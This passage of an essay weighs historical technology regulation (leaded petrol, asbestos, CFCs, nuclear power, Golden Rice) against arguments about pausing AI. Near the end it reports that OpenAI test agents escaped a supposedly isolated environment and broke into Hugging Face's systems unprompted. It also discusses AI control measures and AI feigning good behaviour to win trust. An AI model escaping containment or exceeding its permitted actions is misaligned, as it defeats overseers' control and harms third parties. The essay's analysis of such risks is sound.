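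In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that this was true of the whole country. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they would have without pollution. The industry kept asking for proof. In 1975 one of its defenders complained that people who wanted companies to prove leaded petrol safe had never defined "proof". This was a fair complaint about Touart's rule, since nobody can show conclusively that a substance never harms anyone. But Kehoe's rule had the same defect, because its supporters could always find some remaining uncertainty in the evidence of harm.

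Nriagu estimated that American petrol put more than six million tons of lead into the air between 1926 and 1985. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) used blood tests and records of leaded petrol use to estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person and nearly six for those born in the late 1960s. Some of the lead in their blood came from paint and pipes, and the total depends on how steeply IQ falls at low levels of exposure. Even half that loss would be an enormous harm from a petrol additive. Henderson's colleagues had told him in 1925 that other substances could also prevent knocking, so restricting leaded petrol might have required fairly little sacrifice.

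Leaded petrol declined partly because the standard of proof changed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions would "endanger" public health. When the agency ordered refiners to cut lead, Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order, ruling that the EPA had to show only a significant risk of harm, not that harm had already happened. The agency still had to justify its rule, but it no longer had to meet Kehoe's standard of proven harm. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to new cars. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that it took sixty years to remove lead from petrol, compared with two to introduce it. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990.

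### Asbestos and CFCs

Warnings about asbestos were neglected for even longer. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp, glass-like dust was injuring workers. Britain first limited the dust in some factories in 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Because the cancers asbestos causes can take forty years to develop, more than 2,000 people in Britain still die each year of mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely has any other cause.

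The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Dutch researchers have estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved €19 billion. We should weigh these benefits against the fires that asbestos prevented, though by 1965 builders had alternatives for many of its fireproofing uses.

CFCs are the best case for regulating a technology after it is in use. Midgley, who had found the lead additive, also led the team that developed CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. They worked well, and nobody had a specific reason to worry about them until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised, much as Kehoe had, to stop production if reputable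 evidence showed a health hazard. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for that evidence.

British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, governments signed a treaty to cut production of CFCs, while an expedition was still gathering the measurements that would confirm these chemicals as the cause. DuPont announced the following March that it would stop making them. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

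| Technology | Early warning | First national limits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1973 | 1996, for road vehicles |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 |
| CFCs (US) | 1974 | 1978 | 1996, for most production |

Governments responded to CFCs much faster than to lead or asbestos. Molina and Rowland did not work for the manufacturers, and their theory made predictions that other scientists could test. Substitutes were also feasible. Regulation succeeded even though CFCs were already in use, but it depended on people being willing to act before the evidence was complete. Governments would probably have acted later if they had insisted on the proof DuPont asked for.

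### Nuclear power

If a government shuts down a reactor and coal plants replace its electricity, some people will die from the air pollution. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that generating a terawatt-hour of electricity from coal in Europe causes about 25 deaths, nearly all from air pollution, compared with about three for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause roughly 200 deaths annually, and replacing it with gas about 23. Coal plants with modern filters do less harm, but still far more than nuclear power.

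In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in the German nuclear closures that began with Angela Merkel's moratorium, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Many other countries have also prevented or discouraged nuclear plants, and AI Impacts writes that this has sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year.

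Lang (2017), whose work AI Impacts cites, gives a far higher number. He estimates that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide by 2015 if reactors had kept spreading and getting cheaper as quickly as they did before the 1970s. That is a useful upper limit, but few technologies keep up their early rate of growth for half a century.

It is also hard to say how much of the decline was due to fear. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, that American utilities were already abandoning reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and customers were using less electricity than the utilities had forecast. Regulation also raised construction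 costs, but some of those plants would have gone unbuilt anyway.

The deaths from coal also happened partly because governments did not heed earlier warnings. London's coal smog killed thousands of people in December 1952, yet governments demanded much more evidence of safety from the builders of reactors than from the owners of old coal plants. A rule that makes only new technologies prove their safety can be dangerous because it protects whatever people already use, however harmful.

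Some people expect disaster if governments stop AI for good. Scott Alexander, for example, has given a more than 50% chance that a world without AI would end up dead or in severe decline within a century. Heninger responds with the example of American nuclear power. He accepts that restraining it probably slowed economic growth, but he doesn't think the 45 years that followed were catastrophic.

Heninger's point is a good reply to predictions of collapse, and it also limits how much anyone can claim for the nuclear example. Restraint can kill thousands of people a year and still leave a country rich, stable and able to reverse the policy. But this doesn't show that the restraint was worth it. A country can get through a bad policy without much disruption because the deaths it causes are scattered through the hospital statistics. It probably also helped that coal and gas could replace uranium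 in generating electricity.

### Golden Rice and the strep A vaccine

Golden Rice is the usual example of the harm done by opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists announced it in 2000 after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack the vitamin, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Yet no country let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially until the Philippines approved it in 2021. In 2024 a Philippine court ordered cultivation to stop until the government submitted proof that the rice was safe.

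Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that ten years of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. They applied the reasoning about waiting for information that Arrow and Fisher had developed for wilderness. To justify the delay, the Indian authorities would have had to believe that introducing the rice carried costs of at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman saw no good evidence of costs that large, and took the figure as a measure of the opponents' political power.

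The estimate assumes that golden rice was ready, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and the much richer one dates from 2005. Plant breeders then spent years moving the new genes into varieties that Asian farmers wanted, and one leading candidate gave disappointing harvests in field trials. Opponents and regulators are therefore responsible for only part of the delay. That part may still have led to many thousands of deaths, even though health workers were giving many children vitamin A capsules in the meantime. It is hard to find a benefit that offsets those deaths, since food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had all found the rice safe to eat by 2018.

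The restriction on strep A vaccines, Grace's first example of excessive caution, followed a real scare. In 1969 doctors in Boston reported three cases of rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent, among 21 children they had given an experimental version. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A material in a class of bacterial vaccines. The rule, which the FDA did not withdraw until 2005, discouraged research for decades.

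A temporary halt after those three cases seems reasonable, but a 26-year rule is much harder to defend, particularly since researchers had long been working on purified vaccines that left out the suspect parts of the bacterium. We can't simply multiply Grace's figure of 500,000 deaths a year by 26, though, because the rule wasn't the only obstacle. The science was also difficult, and no company had a strep A vaccine on the market twenty years after the FDA withdrew the rule. Most of the deaths are also in poor countries, where drug companies have little prospect of profit. But if the rule delayed a working vaccine by even one year, and the vaccine would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, then the delay led to about 50,000 deaths, far more than the number of people a bad trial could have harmed.

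With leaded petrol, the vaccine and the rice, the party with the burden of proof had trouble meeting it because the rule made evidence scarce. Kehoe's industry controlled most of the research on lead, so critics struggled to prove harm. The FDA's rule discouraged the trials that could have shown a strep A vaccine to be safe.

### Counting the false alarms

Opponents of precaution often say that needless scares are common, but only one group of researchers seems to have checked systematically. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its first collection of neglected warnings, published in 2001, its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which governments had taken precautions against something harmless. No suitable examples emerged, so Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner later looked for some. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and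 Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was the first paper to report their count.

They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. They checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels, or of national agencies if there were none, or of published research if there were neither. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists now had "high confidence" (at least about 67%) that the risk did not exist.

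| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The activity carried other risks that the critics had ignored | 7 |
| The precaution created, or would have created, a risk of its own | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize to make up for blight losses that turned out to be small. Only the other two cases involved restraining a product. Saccharin stayed on sale in the US, but from 1977 it had to carry a cancer warning because it caused tumours in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now think doesn't operate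 in people. The FDA approved no new uses of irradiation, which kills germs in food, from the late 1960s until the 1980s.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their work does show that critics of regulation chose examples carelessly, listing acid rain, dioxin and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms. But the study gives little idea of how often governments restrain things needlessly.

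The sample came from books by people with a case to make, so it can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how uncertain cases are treated. Four out of 88 is about 5%. Among just the four false alarms and the 28 real risks, it is one in eight. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in every one, it would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Hansen and Tickner don't count uncertain cases as false alarms, so their method puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a precaution was unnecessary.

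Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of such a count but objected to how Hansen and Tickner carried it out. He thought they had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that others might classify the cases somewhat differently, and they published the whole list so that others could repeat the exercise. Some of their verdicts do look generous to the regulators. For example, they classified GM organisms under uncertain evidence, although scientists already broadly agreed that the approved foods were safe.

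The biggest problem with Hansen and Tickner's count is that they asked only whether a risk existed, when a restriction on a real risk can still do more harm than good. Radiation from reactors is dangerous, so nuclear power could never qualify as a false alarm in their study, even if the coal that replaced it killed a hundred times as many people. They actually excluded it because its critics had other worries, such as radioactive waste and cost. The strep A rule would not clearly qualify either, because the first vaccine may have made children ill. The count therefore largely omits lost benefits, which critics of precaution complain about most. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that working out the net cost of a mistaken rule would take a full assessment, including what people used instead.

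American officials estimated that the benefits of food irradiation were two to three times its costs, and that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner answer that better hygiene could prevent much of the disease that irradiation would prevent. They also think that false alarms can encourage innovation, as when doubts about saccharin helped other sweeteners. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who credits false alarms with the alternatives they encouraged would also have to credit leaded petrol with the cleaner fuels that replaced it.

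The collections of missed alarms have a similar bias in the other direction. The European Environment Agency estimates that late action on known hazards has led to millions of deaths, and the individual histories support this. But the agency chose its cases largely because they had gone wrong. Only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe governments that took precautions. The volumes cover hazards such as asbestos in detail but leave out the thousands of chemicals that did no noticeable damage.

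### Did the custom work?

Most technologies that nobody restrained seem to have done far more good than harm. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and nearly all the rest went to other people. A rule that discourages inventors therefore mostly hurts others. This is probably the strongest historical argument for letting people try things by default, and it still holds after counting the harm done by lead and asbestos.

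Most technologies turned out well, but that is not enough to decide whether makers should have to prove safety first. Imagine 1,000 technologies, of which 990 each bring a gain of 1 and ten each do harm of 40 before anyone stops them. Leaving them all alone brings a net gain of 590. Now suppose that every maker must prove safety first, which prevents all the harm but delays the harmless technologies. If the delay reduces each gain by a tenth, the total rises to 891, so requiring proof is better even though 99% of the technologies are harmless. If the delay halves each gain, the total is only 495, and requiring no proof would have been better. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much of the gain is lost to delay as well as on how many technologies are dangerous.

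A narrower rule can do better. Suppose that specialists give early warnings about 50 of the technologies, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and that only the makers of those 50 have to prove safety. Even if the delay halves each gain, the total is 889, because only 42 harmless technologies are delayed and only two harmful ones get through. A participant in Elmore's thread proposed this kind of divided burden. The rule helps only if the warnings are informative. If specialists picked their 50 at random, they would catch an average of only 0.5 harmful technologies, and the rule would do slightly more harm than good.

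Nobody knows how informative early warnings have been. Clark was right about leaded petrol, Deane about asbestos, and Molina and Rowland about CFCs. The scientists who worried about recombinant DNA were apparently wrong, as were many of the doctors who feared in-vitro fertilisation. As with the tally of pauses, calculating a success rate would require a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcomes, but the European Environment Agency and the critics of regulation compiled their lists afterwards.

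Society mostly corrected its mistakes, as supporters of the custom can also point out, but often too late for the people who had been hurt. Americans no longer put lead in their cars' petrol, but earlier generations cannot recover the IQ points they lost. The ozone layer is recovering, but asbestos is still killing people who worked with it decades ago. The harm from mistaken restraint can be just as permanent. India could plant Golden Rice next year, and a country that closed its reactors can build new ones, but neither would undo the harm to children who lacked vitamin A or people who breathed the coal smoke.

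On this evidence, it makes sense to let people go ahead with a new technology when nobody has a credible, specific reason to expect serious harm. This presumption favours Belrose, but it is weaker than the one she needs. It does not support Kehoe's standard, under which critics had to show actual harm while the industry did most of the research. It also does not establish how strong a warning has to be before the burden moves to the developer. People survived all of these mistakes and could notice them and change the rules, which would be impossible after a mistake that caused human extinction.

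## Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

People can reasonably infer something about a new medicine from old ones. Whether they can infer anything about frontier AI from petrol additives and refrigerators depends on the reference class they choose, and every new case belongs to many classes. An insurer assessing a forty-year-old marathon runner who smokes could group him with runners, who tend to live longer than smokers, or with smokers, and can't tell from the death rates alone which group to use.

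### Dragons, livestock and hair clips

The critic who asked Elmore why the burden of proof belonged on AI companies argued that nobody should assume in advance that AI is different from earlier technologies, without claiming that it is the same. The commenter who brought up dragons asked why anyone would assume that it is the same. This commenter thought it was a mistake to class dragons with pigs, cows or even lions, and that anyone who did so should at least admit it would be surprising if the same transport rules worked for all of them. The commenter thought AI needed its own analysis by default because it can invent other technologies, give strategic advice, act on its own and copy itself. The critic agreed that AI would eventually do these things, and that governments should probably regulate it heavily when it does.

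Elmore argued more fully against treating all technologies alike in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023). A bucket error means treating separate things as one, as when a girl thinks that misspelling a word means she can't be a writer. Elmore thinks people do this with "technology", which covers ploughs, controlled fire, butterfly hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses. All of them apply knowledge of the natural world, but that is very little help in predicting whether the next one will do good. She adds that people who celebrate technology's record tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which they class as "weapons". AI could just as accurately be classed as a "weapon" or, once it is advanced enough, an "alien mind".

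In a comment on Elmore's essay, Matthew Barnett said he mostly agreed, but he defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it to "lying is bad", which is usually true and reminds him to look for strong evidence before making an exception. He also suspected that many people, perhaps most, are too gloomy about new technologies while happily using those of ten years ago. The comparison with lying is not very close, though, because lies are usually wrong for the same reason, that they deceive somebody, whereas a glucose monitor is good and a computer virus bad for unrelated reasons.

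Barnett thought his rule applied to AI, because he expected great benefits from it and had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone could expect a wonderful outcome with 90% probability and still find the other 10% unacceptable, especially since it would be hard to change course. Barnett agreed that the risk was "way too high" and said he strongly supported careful regulation, even though he thought AI would probably be good, like most technologies. His rule is about what usually happens, so it is a poor guide to a decision that depends on the other 10% of cases.

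### What Laplace's rule gives

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of something from a short record, even if it has never happened. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If we count 1,000 past technologies, none of which caused human extinction, the chance that the next one does is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If we count only the three that one commenter thought anyone could seriously have called a threat to human survival (nuclear weapons, some bioweapons research and perhaps CFCs), then *n* = 3 and the chance is 1/5, or 20%. Leaving out CFCs, which nobody feared in advance, raises it to 25%. These estimates draw on the same history, in which humanity survived every technology, and differ only in which technologies they count.

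Most of the 20% comes from Laplace's starting assumption. He treated every possible chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary technologies to the record, one harmless and one fatal. With only three real cases, the imaginary ones make up two-fifths of the record and include its only extinction. Someone else might start from 1%, and be as confident in it as if they had seen 100 technologies, one of them fatal. The three feared technologies would hardly change that estimate.

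| Starting assumption | Before counting any technology | After three feared technologies | After 1,000 technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's (two imaginary cases, one fatal) | 50% | 20% | 0.10% |
| More optimistic (100 imaginary cases, one fatal) | 1% | 0.97% | 0.09% |

With 1,000 technologies, the estimate depends much more on which class of technologies we choose than on the starting assumption. Whether someone arrives at 0.1% or 20% is determined by what they decide to count. If we counted each of America's 12 million patents as a technology, Laplace's rule would put the risk from AI at about one in 12 million, with most of the evidence coming from inventions like hair clips.

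Laplace's rule also assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of going wrong, and that the trials are otherwise independent, like repeated tosses of one bent coin. But technologies have become more powerful over time, and a plough never had the same chance of ending humanity as a hydrogen bomb. People also respond to what they have seen. The three feared technologies turned out as they did partly because governments restricted them, so their record is better evidence about feared technologies that governments restrict than about those they leave alone. Technologies can also make each other more dangerous, as when an AI system helps somebody to make a pathogen. Finally, nuclear weapons have not killed everyone so far, but thousands of them still exist, so it is too early to count them as a success.

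### Records kept by survivors

Elmore says people sometimes tell her that the world has never ended before. She answers that it has ended for most species, and that if it had ended for us, nobody would be around to say it had only happened once. Any species that still exists has no extinction of its own in its past, even if it survived only by luck.

Nick Bostrom makes a related point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). There might also be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it, and we could not uninvent it. Bostrom thinks we have not drawn one yet because we have been lucky, and doubts that we have been especially careful. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb at home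 from ordinary materials. Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research.

Drawing many white balls from the urn doesn't rule out a black one, but the analogy is not evidence that the urn contains a black ball or that AI is that ball. A ball's colour is also fixed before anyone draws it, whereas the harm a technology does depends partly on what people do next. Supporters of a pause think it is worthwhile for that reason.

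In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to calculate how far survival distorts the historical record of disasters. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 200 such planets, 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on ten of those. Of the 110 planets that still had people, only ten, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, so people judging by their own history would underestimate the 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". The "anthropic shadow" is their name for the disasters that nobody could find in their own past.

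Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't easily have had different evidence. He compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher looks for people aged 100, none of them can have died of a heart attack, so their survival is no evidence that the diet is healthy. But if the researcher picks the same people at random when they are young, and they all reach 100, their survival is good evidence that it is. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is more like the second study. A Martian who watched the Earth from a safe distance and saw humanity survive for a long time would conclude that fatal eruptions were rare there. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should conclude the same.

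Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where each major technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 1,000 safe ones, where the chance is 0.1%. After fifty technologies, there are still people on about five of the dangerous planets and 951 of the safe ones. If you are alive and don't know which kind of planet you are on, you should be more than 99% sure that it is a safe one. The calculation of Ćirković and colleagues is correct for someone who already knows the real chance, but we are trying to estimate that chance, and our survival is evidence about it.

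Thomas admits that one step in his argument, about how to reason when you don't know which observer you are, is bound to be controversial. He seems to have the stronger case, but this helps opponents of a pause less than it might appear. After only three technologies, people would remain on 729 of the dangerous planets and 997 of the safe ones, so a survivor should be just 58% sure of being on a safe one. A short record is therefore weak evidence even if survivorship doesn't distort it. A long record is strong evidence about the kinds of technology it contains, but whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI is one of those kinds. Ćirković and colleagues were also writing mainly about natural disasters, and noted that it is generally difficult to learn about man-made ones from the distant past.

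Our evidence about past technologies includes near misses and smaller disasters, which leave survivors who remember them, as well as the fact that humanity survived. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after twenty years' absence probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and by one estimate it killed 700,000 people. Ćirković and colleagues accept that scientists can partly correct for the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because nobody survives to observe an extinction, by extrapolating from smaller asteroid impacts, though they list several difficulties. If technologies that kill everyone were common, we would expect to have seen more that killed a tenth of us. This is reassuring about technology in general, but less so about any danger that appears only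 above a threshold, because an AI system too weak to escape from its makers would teach us little about one that was strong enough.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case that the past is a good guide. They assume that well-established patterns will hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have shown that they were offering an alternative to the view of AI as exceptional.

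Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on the pattern that powerful technologies spread slowly. A developer invents a method, then companies build products with it, then people learn to use them and reorganise their work, and each stage takes time. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same delay in AI. Most of the roughly 50 uses of machine learning they examined for making decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums, relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

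AI also takes longer to develop and adopt where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use, partly because it had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed two decades because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

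If AI spreads slowly, people have time to keep it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can do this without having to give AI the right goals. They can limit what each system has access to, monitor it, add switches that stop it automatically, and use simpler, more reliable systems to supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose customers and licences, as some makers of self-driving cars did, and want regulation where markets fail. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system that took instructions so literally would fail much earlier, perhaps by stealing paperclips from a shop, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They accept that an AI might behave well to win trust, but regard this as an engineering problem that better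 AI will also help to solve.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further observations settled the matter. The comparison is good, but it doesn't clearly favour continuing to develop AI. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, waiting is most valuable when we expect to learn whether an irreversible harm is coming, as long as the research can continue while we wait.

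AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that society can set speculative risks aside in this way and that advanced AI will spread slowly. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects might well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this wouldn't show that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. That seems right, since slow adoption is evidence of how much time we will have to react to AI's effects, but not of what those effects will be.

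Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. This is consistent with their heavy use of the history of electricity. Many technologies have spread through an economy, so we can learn how that usually goes, but none has wiped out its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't be cited for the view that history shows the risk to be small. They also describe what they take to be the median outcome, and leave out military AI, while most supporters of a pause are worried about outcomes far worse than the median.

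Their case against drastic restrictions has a different basis. They think estimates of the risk vary too widely to use in a cost-benefit calculation, and that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right, such as funding research, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because one leak or failure could then do enormous damage.

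They developed this in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The essay treats a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. This is a form of Belrose's claim without the appeal to custom. A pause passed by Congress would not bypass normal lawmaking. It would restrict people not directly responsible if the fear is that terrorists will misuse AI, but if the fear is that a company's own system will escape, the company is responsible.

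As a warning, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the American government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which it feared would protect criminals. It criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Another example is programs that find flaws in software, which have worked for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they mostly ended up helping defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was not painless, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

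They also point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which governments can control, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known, so they conclude that governments can't contain AI for long. Bostrom would draw a more alarming conclusion from the same fact, because he used the term "black ball" for a dangerous technology that is easy to copy. The researchers who want to halt training by restricting chip production think AI does have a physical bottleneck.

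### Where the comparison might fail

People who think AI is unlike earlier technologies mostly point to four features: it can act on its own, it develops quickly, it can help build its successors, and its makers are warning about it. None of these is completely new, so their argument depends on how far AI differs in degree.

Unlike a car with faulty brakes, an AI agent can choose a target. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The closest precedent is the computer worm. In 1988 a student released one that spread by itself and disabled several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. But that worm could only follow the instructions its author had written, while the agents found their own way in. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they expect control to work this way, with people noticing a failure in testing, stopping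 it and learning from it. The attack fits less well with their view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, since it happened before any release.

The evidence on how fast AI will spread is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay cites average American growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI, all of which they would expect of a normal technology. But they also say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and that attackers don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. Dangerous abilities may therefore spread within months, while useful applications take decades. The usual practice of regulating after harm appears works only if regulators can catch up, but governments took about fifty years to limit lead in petrol, and the EU's 2024 rules for high-risk AI systems still did not apply at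 the end of 2026.

People have long used technologies to build better ones. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, for example, and AI already helps develop AI. The worry is that people might no longer be needed in the process. If AI did 80% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go five times as fast. At 99% it would go a hundred times as fast, and at 100% human speed would no longer limit it. Progress could therefore look fairly normal until automation was nearly complete. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unlimited self-improvement is possible but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and they argue that faster research would not make companies adopt AI faster. OpenAI's warning against fully autonomous self-improvement in September 2026 suggests that the company takes the possibility seriously, but also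 that people were still involved in the process.

The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs insisted that their products were safe. By contrast, employees of frontier AI companies and the heads of OpenAI called in 2026 for ways to slow or limit what they were building. Warnings from people who make money from the product are usually worth listening to, but they can also serve a company's interests by making its product sound powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

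Inventors have also sincerely warned about their own technology and apparently been wrong. Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter about their recombinant DNA technique, and the danger never appeared. Those biologists were worried about particular experiments, and within a year or so they could design ways to contain them. AI developers are worried about systems that don't exist yet, so they have less evidence for their warnings, which are also harder to disprove.

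Someone who finds all four differences convincing might still not want a pause. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is not normal. It argues that if AI gives attackers unprecedented abilities, Western countries can't safely slow down their defences while their adversaries speed up. This worry is reasonable if a pause binds only one side, but much less so if it also binds the adversaries.

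## What evidence would meet the burden, and whether it exists

If Belrose was right that people who want a pause have to prove their case, they can succeed only if some evidence would persuade their opponents. Several opponents said in 2023 what evidence would persuade them, and by December 2026 AI agents had done at least one of the things people had asked about.

### What would have changed people's minds

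Aaronson thought "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. His reader Alexis Hunt thought this was the wrong thing to wait for. Hunt expected few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to AI, but "a lot of statistics", which would be worse. In Hunt's example, an engineer relies on an AI instead of checking the plans for a building, the AI is wrong, and the building collapses. Hunt would blame the engineer for neglecting a duty. Somebody like that engineer is nearly always involved between a model and a disaster, so a person who assigns blame this way could see AI do a great deal of harm without Aaronson's condition ever being met.

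Elmore's critic wanted to wait for concrete harms, but did not say whether one loss of control would justify regulation before training if the developers managed to shut the system down. Gerald Monroe wanted a measurement or benchmark that showed the danger.

Belrose's condition, that the benefits of a pause clearly and significantly outweigh the costs, is harder to meet. An accident alone can't show this, because people would still disagree about whether a pause would have prevented it. She later wrote a note opposing even a successful global pause, so she would now be even harder to persuade. Barnett supported careful regulation in 2023, but his 2026 essay defends speeding AI up.

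Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has moved partway toward supporting a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers had something worth studying, and he wanted companies to slow down.

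### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and ran the models in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it intended neither and that both were by-products of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

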